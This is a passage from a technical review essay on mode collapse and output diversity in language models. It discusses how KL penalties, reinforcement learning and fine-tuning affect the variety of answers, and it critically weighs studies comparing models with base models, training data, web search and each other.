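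Wang and colleagues prove that, under the penalty, the probability of a valid next step stays tied to its probability in the base model. This protects valid steps that the base model already takes fairly often, but it also holds back those it rarely takes. They use this to explain the conflicting results in the literature, since the penalty helps when the base model is capable but can block learning when it is weak.

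### When all correct answers earn the same reward

Mathematics and coding tasks usually give a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 otherwise. Two correct answers therefore get the same reward, so π* keeps the ratio between their probabilities in the reference model, whatever the value of β. The correct answers stay as diverse among themselves as they were before training, so this is not collapse if collapse means a large fall in diversity after training. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a second cause of collapse because a rare correct answer stays rare compared with a common one, and they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

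Their own experiment suggests that the objective alone doesn't explain the loss of diversity. They trained Qwen2.5 3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with equal rewards for both. Across many penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. Because the rewards were equal, the best policy would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, these runs became more one-sided than the best policy, and any run that ended on 2 moved toward the number that the base model was less likely to output.

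Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, offer an explanation for the fall in entropy during training based on sampling noise. Suppose a policy gives each of two correct answers 50% of the time, and a small batch of samples pushes these probabilities to 60% and 40%. A push in the other direction is equally likely, so the average probability of each answer doesn't change, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. A later update may restore some of it, but Huang and colleagues prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, the expected entropy falls with each update. They found the same decline when every sample got a reward of −1, although this penalizes common answers most often.

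Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a cause of mode collapse that doesn't require noise. In their simplified model of training, each answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. If two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20% and the policy is otherwise wrong, both have an advantage of 0.5. Their scores rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common answer's lead grows. The advantages shrink as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, which slows the process.

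In Sinha and colleagues' noise-free model, a KL penalty of any strength would eventually restore the reference model's ratio between equally rewarded answers, because the penalty changes the objective's optimum to π*. Sinha and colleagues, however, call collapse inevitable when training maximizes expected reward, and say that a KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning. In practice, a weak penalty may act too slowly to outweigh the noise.

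There are at least three proposed remedies:

- Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its answer appears in the current group of samples, so that rare correct answers get more credit. On a grid with four equally good regions, standard training (GRPO) settled on one of them, while their method found all four.
- GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in π*. Many of their runs then gave 1 and 2 about equally often.
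- Huang and colleagues penalize the divergence only among correct answers. Their penalty preserves the variety of correct answers and restricts gains in accuracy less than an ordinary one, because moving probability from wrong answers to right ones costs nothing.

The evidence for GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is weaker on open-ended prompts. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on chat data and counted the meaning classes in its answers to a test set of creative questions. The base model averaged 4.01 classes, GRPO 3.96, and their method 4.14 with a reverse penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors are about 0.25, so GRPO caused no clear loss for their method to fix. Every kind of training lowered diversity measured with embeddings, and their method did no better than GRPO on that measure.

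### Forward KL and other divergences

Another proposal is to penalize the forward divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π). Researchers often call this direction *mode-covering* and the reverse direction *mode-seeking*, because the forward divergence is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an output that the reference model can produce.

A finite forward divergence guarantees that every class keeps a nonzero probability, but that probability may be negligible. At 0.5 nats, a class with a probability of 5% under the reference model could have fallen below one in a million.

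The labels can also mislead about training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a policy with one mode for old knowledge and another for a new task. Minimizing the forward divergence to the new target can pull probability away from the old mode, while minimizing the reverse divergence can shift the new mode and leave the old one intact. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual contrast between the two divergences applies to models too simple to match their target. A flexible model can match a target with several modes by minimizing either divergence.

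They also show that adding a forward penalty to a reward doesn't amount to minimizing the forward divergence from any fixed target. The best policy is instead

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so changing the direction doesn't help rare correct answers. It does make a difference when rewards are unequal. In the example with the river and the thief, the river keeps 7.8% of the probability at β = 0.01 with a forward penalty, compared with 0.02% with a reverse one. For small β, the share of a lower-reward answer shrinks in proportion to β with the forward penalty and exponentially with the reverse one. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that both penalties can lead to collapse, but the forward one gets there much more slowly.

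Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these comparisons in *The Choice of Divergence*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries in SQL, then measured how many problems it solved in at least one of several attempts. This measures diversity indirectly, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. The table also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative that compares both distributions with their average.

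| Penalty | Same SQL dataset, 16 attempts | Different SQL dataset, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| None (GRPO) | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On the dataset used for training, the reverse penalty did as well as the forward one and better than no penalty. It was weaker on other tasks, and in mathematics it did worse than no penalty. Li and colleagues also found that the reverse penalty led to a single style of solution and the forward penalty to several.

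The direction of the divergence may not be the only reason for these gaps. Li and colleagues applied the forward and Jensen–Shannon penalties only to problems that the original model had solved in at least six of eight attempts, with no penalty on harder ones. They calculated the penalties on stored answers from the original model, so the policy kept rehearsing what it could already do. When they used all the problems for both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon penalty, accuracy with 16 attempts rose to 76.6% and 90.3% on the two SQL datasets, but accuracy on a single attempt fell to 57.4%, below the 58.5% from training without a penalty. Splitting the problems is therefore not necessary to preserve variety, though rehearsal might be.

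Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the reverse penalty worked better for training Qwen3 1.7B on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the forward penalty worked much better, but the reference was an adjusted copy of the current policy. The forward penalty mainly stopped the policy from discarding plausible tokens, whereas a reverse penalty would have forced it to imitate this rough reference closely.

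*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) lets the policy concentrate on fewer answers as long as they are correct, rather than making it match the reference model's probabilities. After an error, it pulls the policy back towards the set of tokens that the reference model gives with high confidence. This protects access to alternatives during training but, by design, allows the effective number to fall.

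## Comparing a model with its base, with people and with earlier models

An effective number of 3 is high or low only in comparison with something else. Claims that a model has collapsed, or that AI writing is becoming more uniform, always compare one measurement with another. Whether such a claim holds can depend on the standard of comparison, which might be a base model, the training data, a web search, people or older models.

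### Three training routes from one base model

The most detailed comparison of a base model with its descendants is the study of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues published in April 2026. The developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after every stage of post-training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. They are the base model and its descendants along three routes:

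- *Think* models learn from 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, then go through preference training and reinforcement learning.
- *Instruct* models start from the fine-tuned Think model. They learn from 2.2 million further examples, which come from more sources and contain no reasoning traces, and then go through the same two later stages.
- *RL-Zero* models, of which there are six, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

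The 15 tasks cover summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, the researchers drew 16 replies and measured the mean distance between the embeddings of the final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
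|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row doesn't show that fine-tuning increased diversity. The fine-tuning started from a Think model with 38% of the base model's diversity and ended with 62%. Training on broader data therefore restored some of the diversity that training on narrow data had removed. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the number of teachers matters, and advise against using only one or two. This is plausible, but the two data sets also differ in other ways, such as the presence of reasoning traces, and no run changed only the number of teachers.

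RL-Zero models kept their diversity partly because they changed less. A language model judge rated their stories better than the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% of the time for the final Think and Instruct models.

Every model ran at a temperature of 0.6, which is lower than recommended for the base model and might have distorted the comparison. At its recommended settings, the base model's average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, a small difference compared with the losses in the table. But the researchers checked only the base model, so it is unknown how large the gap would be if every model ran at temperature 1.

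A fall in diversity after fine-tuning also doesn't show that fine-tuning created the model's favorite answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general instructions and 30 metaphors, which taught the format but avoided the test topics and their usual comparisons. The resulting model still had a favorite comparison for each of time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though its metaphors for hope were more varied.

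In further runs, they added one example metaphor for each topic. When the example used the model's favorite comparison, 48% to 92% of replies used it too, compared with only 1% to 12% when the example used the sixth most common. A single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. They conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify favorites but not introduce them. That is too strong, because the model learned an implausible time metaphor from just five to seven copies. The experiment shows that strengthening an existing favorite takes fewer examples than creating a new one.

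### Stable wording, narrower meaning

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in four ways and got different estimates of how much was lost. The table shows averages over the tasks for the base model and the final model of two routes.

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Vendi Score (maximum 16) | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Adjusted distinct-n | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
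| Contradiction score (without code) | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

Wording became more varied on average, while embeddings moved closer together. For stories by the Think model, adjusted distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the increase in distinct-n may come from repetition within the base models' replies, which lowers their scores because distinct-n pools the n-grams of all 16 replies. The pattern has exceptions, such as school mathematics problems, where the Think model's adjusted distinct-n fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

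The contradiction score comes from an entailment classifier that compares replies sentence by sentence. A score of 0 means the replies entail each other, 1 means they are neutral, and a score above 1 means they contradict each other on balance. This score fell much less than embedding distance. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the embedding distance between the Think model's replies fell by 78%, but the replies still contradicted each other on balance.

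Two replies on opposite sides of a question can have similar embeddings, so measuring similarity with embeddings may overestimate the loss of viewpoints. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions were real differences of opinion or just inconsistency. The classifier was also trained on single sentences, and matching sentences by their position in a reply is a crude way to compare long texts. There is strong evidence that replies became more alike in content, but weaker evidence that they converged on one opinion.

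### Errors and the variety of correct answers

A base model often looks diverse because it makes many different mistakes. If a is the share of correct outputs, the entropy over all meaning classes is

H = h(a) + a·H_c + (1 − a)·H_w

where H_c is the entropy among correct outputs, H_w is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) comes from the split between right and wrong. Training that removes errors changes all the terms except H_c.

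Suppose that half of a base model's outputs are correct, split evenly between two methods, and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors. The table compares this model with two policies that are always correct.

| Policy | Effective number, all outputs | Effective number, correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.9 | 2 |
| Always right, both methods | 2 | 2 |
| Always right, one method | 1 | 1 |

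Measured over all outputs, both trained policies seem to have collapsed, although only one has lost a method. Filtering by correctness separates them.

Karouzos and colleagues did this for six tasks with checkable answers. The filtered figures include only prompts with at least two correct outputs. The table compares embedding distances for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall in distance among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

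| Task | All outputs, base → Instruct | Correct outputs, base → Instruct | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
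| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, almost the entire fall disappears after filtering, while on IFEval almost all of it remains. Karouzos and colleagues quote somewhat lower shares in their text, including 38% for MBPP, so the exact split is uncertain, but HumanEval and IFEval are the two extremes in both sets of figures.

Filtering also makes the two models harder to compare, because their correct outputs come from different prompts. On HumanEval, 18% of the base model's outputs were correct, compared with 81% of Instruct's, so the base model's filtered figure mostly describes easier problems, which may have fewer possible solutions. A fairer comparison would use only the problems that both models solved at least twice.

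The Vendi Score, unlike mean distance, tends to rise with the number of outputs, so comparisons are biased when models have different numbers of correct outputs per prompt. On school mathematics, the base model's correct solutions had a Vendi Score of 1.7 with about 8.5 solutions per problem, and the Think model's had a lower score with about 15. The difference in scores therefore understates the Think model's loss of diversity.

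The variety of correct solutions doesn't explain every benefit of sampling. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of algebra problems. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 points for the model with twice the variety among its correct solutions, and by 7 for the other. They conclude that this variety determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. But all correct solutions to a problem have the same final answer, so their variety can't change the vote. A more likely reason for the larger gain is that that model's wrong answers were more scattered.

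Some tasks, such as summarization, have no correct answer to filter by. When Karouzos and colleagues prevented the Think models from reasoning before they answered, embedding distance for summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This contradicts their conclusion that diversity did not recover in any task. But the share of summaries that the judge preferred to reference summaries fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the recovered variety may have come from poor summaries.

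### Default behavior and steerability

A policy that always compares time to a river when asked for a metaphor might still write about a thief on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, separate these two properties. *Default collapse* means that replies to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective. *In-context steerability* is the ability to adopt another perspective when the prompt asks for it. For a list of m perspectives, one could measure steerability as

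S = (1/m) Σ π(c | x_c)

where x_c is a prompt that asks for perspective c, and π(c | x_c) is the probability that the reply expresses it. Two policies with no default diversity at all can have steerabilities of 95% and 50%.

Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, each with two actions that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each end of six such values. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to answer from either side.

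With supervised fine-tuning, the models were choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions under a neutral prompt well before the end of the first pass through the data. Steerability started high and kept falling as training continued, including on questions about work and family, which were not in the training data. In preference training and reinforcement learning, steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. Measuring only default diversity would have shown little change after the early steps and missed most of the later fall in steerability.

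To find out why steering failed, the researchers asked the models which of the two actions matched a described perspective. When a model didn't follow an instruction, it usually failed this recognition test too. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the defaults mostly unchanged.

Part of the loss may be specific to multiple-choice questions, because the models learned from them to pick one side every time and may have done so regardless of the instruction. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. Because the training was deliberately one-sided, the experiment shows that models can lose steerability but doesn't measure how much ordinary assistants have lost.

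Asking for something unusual is a weaker kind of steering, because the prompt doesn't name the alternative. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five such rewordings of their metaphor prompt with 15 models and 12 topics. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the average *effective rank* within a model from 17.4 to 28.9. Effective rank, much like the Vendi Score, is the exponential of an entropy over eigenvalues, but it describes how many directions the embeddings vary in.

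The rewording clearly changed the text, but there is little evidence that it brought out many new ideas. When a language model labeled the core idea of each reply, the effective number of ideas in the pooled replies rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The most common idea did become less common, falling from 48% to about 35% of the labeled replies, but the share of replies that the model couldn't classify roughly doubled.

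### Distinct answers during reinforcement learning

Another way to study what a policy can produce is to draw many samples and count the different answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics questions. They counted the distinct final answers that appeared during reinforcement learning, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same, and compared this count with the count from an equal number of samples from the starting model.

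Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct answers per question. This alone is not a bad sign, because a mathematics question usually has one correct answer. Nearly all the distinct answers are therefore errors, and a more accurate policy should produce fewer of them. Counting only correct answers doesn't help, because it would usually leave each model with one distinct answer per question.

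Reinforcement learning also produced fewer distinct answers on questions for which no sample had yet been correct. When every answer to a question is wrong, all of them get the same reward, so the question provides no signal for favoring one answer over another. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing spread from questions the model had solved. A policy that keeps repeating the same wrong answers has fewer chances to find the right one. Reinforcement learning solved questions faster at first, but eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the starting model did with the same number of samples.

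The comparison is imperfect because the two methods leave different questions unsolved. The reinforcement learning samples also come from a series of different policies, but pooling policies usually adds variety, so this is unlikely to explain the lower count.

Even with a large number of samples, the starting models averaged fewer than 50 distinct answers per question. Song and colleagues use this as evidence that the set of answers is small enough to track during training. However, the count includes only answers that appeared in the samples, so it is only a lower bound on richness.

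### Outputs and training data

A base model's outputs can be less diverse than the text it was trained on. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses the term *generative monoculture* for outputs that are much less diverse than the available training data for a task. Testing for this is difficult because a training set rarely contains many replies to the same prompt.

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, get around this by comparing similar prompts. They took 20,000 short pieces of training text, each with a prefix of three to five tokens and a continuation of two to four. They then had models write their own continuations of the same prefixes. One matrix, K_X, contains the similarities between prefixes, and another, K_Y, contains the similarities between continuations. Their measure is

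H(Y | X) = H(K_X ∘ K_Y / n) − H(K_X / n)

where ∘ multiplies matching entries, n is the number of pairs, and H is the eigenvalue entropy used in the Vendi Score. Subtracting the second term is meant to remove the variety that comes from the prefixes. The table shows the exponential of the result.

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
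| Model, direct sampling | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, top-p sampling | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, likeliest token every time | 219 | 176 | 179 |

The models scored below their training data in every case. With direct sampling, which uses the model's own probabilities, the gap was 8% to 12%, and truncation made it larger.

These numbers do not measure diversity within a single prompt, as the last row shows. A model that always takes the most likely token gives one continuation for each prefix, so its effective number for any single prompt is 1, but it still scores about two thirds as high as the training data. This is because similar prefixes with different continuations raise the score, even if the model never varies its response to any one of them. The gap is therefore good evidence that the models' continuations were less varied across similar contexts, but weak evidence about how much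 their replies to one prompt vary. Continuations of two to four tokens are also too short to show whether ideas were lost.

### Claims about the world since 2022

Researchers can also track diversity over time by measuring successive models. The largest such study, *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected 1.7 million replies from 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. The models wrote about 155 topics, including people and events from 12 countries and general concepts such as democracy. Each model received 200 differently worded requests per topic, both with and without retrieved web pages.

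A language model then split the replies into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that entailed each other. The researchers rarefied the data to equal coverage and calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

Claim diversity rose over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. But every model was less diverse than web search. GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged an effective number of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for up to 40 web pages found by searching for the topic. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages had lower coverage than the models' replies and the researchers could not always equalize coverage.

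Web search is a useful standard for someone choosing between a search engine and a chatbot, but web pages have many authors. A single author asked to write 200 texts on democracy might also score lower on diversity than the web.

Retrieved web pages raised the models' effective number by 657 on average, from about 940. The increase was larger for topics from countries with more diverse search results. Small models scored higher than large ones. The paper suggests that large models memorize more and therefore concentrate on familiar claims. Errors could also explain the difference, because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones. As with base models, checking claims for correctness could change the ranking.

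The study's 1.7 million replies come to about one for each combination of model, setting, topic and wording, so it measured diversity across prompts, along with some variety inside each reply. So the rise also doesn't mean that newer models give more varied replies when someone repeats a prompt. A model that always gave the same reply to a given wording, but a different reply to each wording, could score very high.

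### Creative replies over the same period

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found a trend in the opposite direction. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The prompts were the 100 requests from Infinity-Chat and a classic creativity test that asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. Each model replied once to each prompt. They grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured the embedding distance between replies from different providers' models within each period.

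On the creativity test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest, but on Infinity-Chat it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 repetitions, which varied the models chosen to represent each provider but kept the prompts fixed. The repetitions therefore don't show how much the result depends on the ten objects.

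The title of the paper asks whether models are becoming *similarly* creative, and its results bear on that question. The further conclusion that models are becoming less creative doesn't follow. For embeddings of length 1, the average distance between replies from models i and j is

D_ij = ½(D_i + D_j) + ½‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

where D_i is the average distance between two replies from model i to the same prompt, and μ_i is the average of its embeddings. A fall in D_ij can mean that each model has become more repetitive, that the models have moved closer together, or both. With one reply per model, D_i is unknown. If replies from the same model are 0.20 apart on average and replies from different models are 0.25 apart, four fifths of the distance between models comes from variation within them.

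The table shows how differently the two studies approached the question.

| | *What and Whose Knowledge?* | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One factual claim | A whole reply |
| Prompts | 200 wordings for each of 155 topics | 10 objects and 100 open-ended requests |
| Comparison | All of one model's claims about a topic | One reply each from two models |
| Measure | Effective number at equal coverage | Embedding distance |
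| Baseline | Web search and earlier models | Earlier models |
| Trend | Up, except for Qwen | Down |

Both trends can be real. Suppose that two early models each make four claims about a topic, with no overlap, and that two later models both make the same eight. The effective number of claims for each model has doubled, while the overlap between the models has gone from none to complete. Someone who reads both models' replies sees eight different claims in either period.

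The same change can also affect embeddings and claim counts differently. If newer models write longer, more detailed replies with the same structure, the number of claims goes up, while the embeddings of whole replies may move closer together. The studies also differ in the periods they cover, since the decline on Infinity-Chat was clearest from 2025 onwards and the claim study has few models from that time. Neither study drew repeated replies to one prompt, so the trend in within-prompt diversity remains unknown.

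### Similarity between models

Measuring the diversity of models one at a time can't show whether they all give the same answers. Suppose ten models each have a single metaphor for time. Each model's entropy is zero, whether they all use the river or each uses a different image. The entropy of their pooled replies is zero in the first case and ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, in the second. As with prompts, the pooled entropy minus the models' average entropy is the mutual information, here between model and reply. It is zero when all the models have the same distribution, however varied that distribution is.

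*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known study of this similarity. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 replies from each model to each Infinity-Chat prompt. Average embedding similarity between replies from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of the same iPhone case shared whole phrases. Possible causes include shared training data and training on other models' outputs, but Jiang and colleagues could not test these because developers keep their training details secret. Using several models may therefore add less variety than one would expect from the number of models.

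How surprising these similarities are depends on the baseline. Replies to different prompts have a typical similarity of only about 0.11, but any two sensible replies to one prompt share a topic and vocabulary. In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that random pairs are a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. To find a better baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs from the same replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. By their estimate, same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The excess similarity is real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

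Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar replies to each prompt came from about eight of the 25 models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be 1 if each model had its own distinct kind of reply, and about 22 if the replies did not depend on which model wrote them. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent writers.

Testing whether different models are more alike than different people would require people's replies to the same prompts. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might choose it often too. Schaeffer and colleagues crowdsourced a small set of replies but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. NoveltyBench compared eight people with one model at a time, so its results can't answer the question either. A matched test would compare one reply from each of 25 people with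 one from each of 25 models.

Creativity tests don't fill this gap. According to *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), studies that compare people and models on these tests contradict each other, probably because their methods differ. Many of the studies also score each answer separately, so a set of similar answers can still score well on originality. In *IDEAFix* (2026), certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still produced similar ideas, which leaned strongly towards digital technology.
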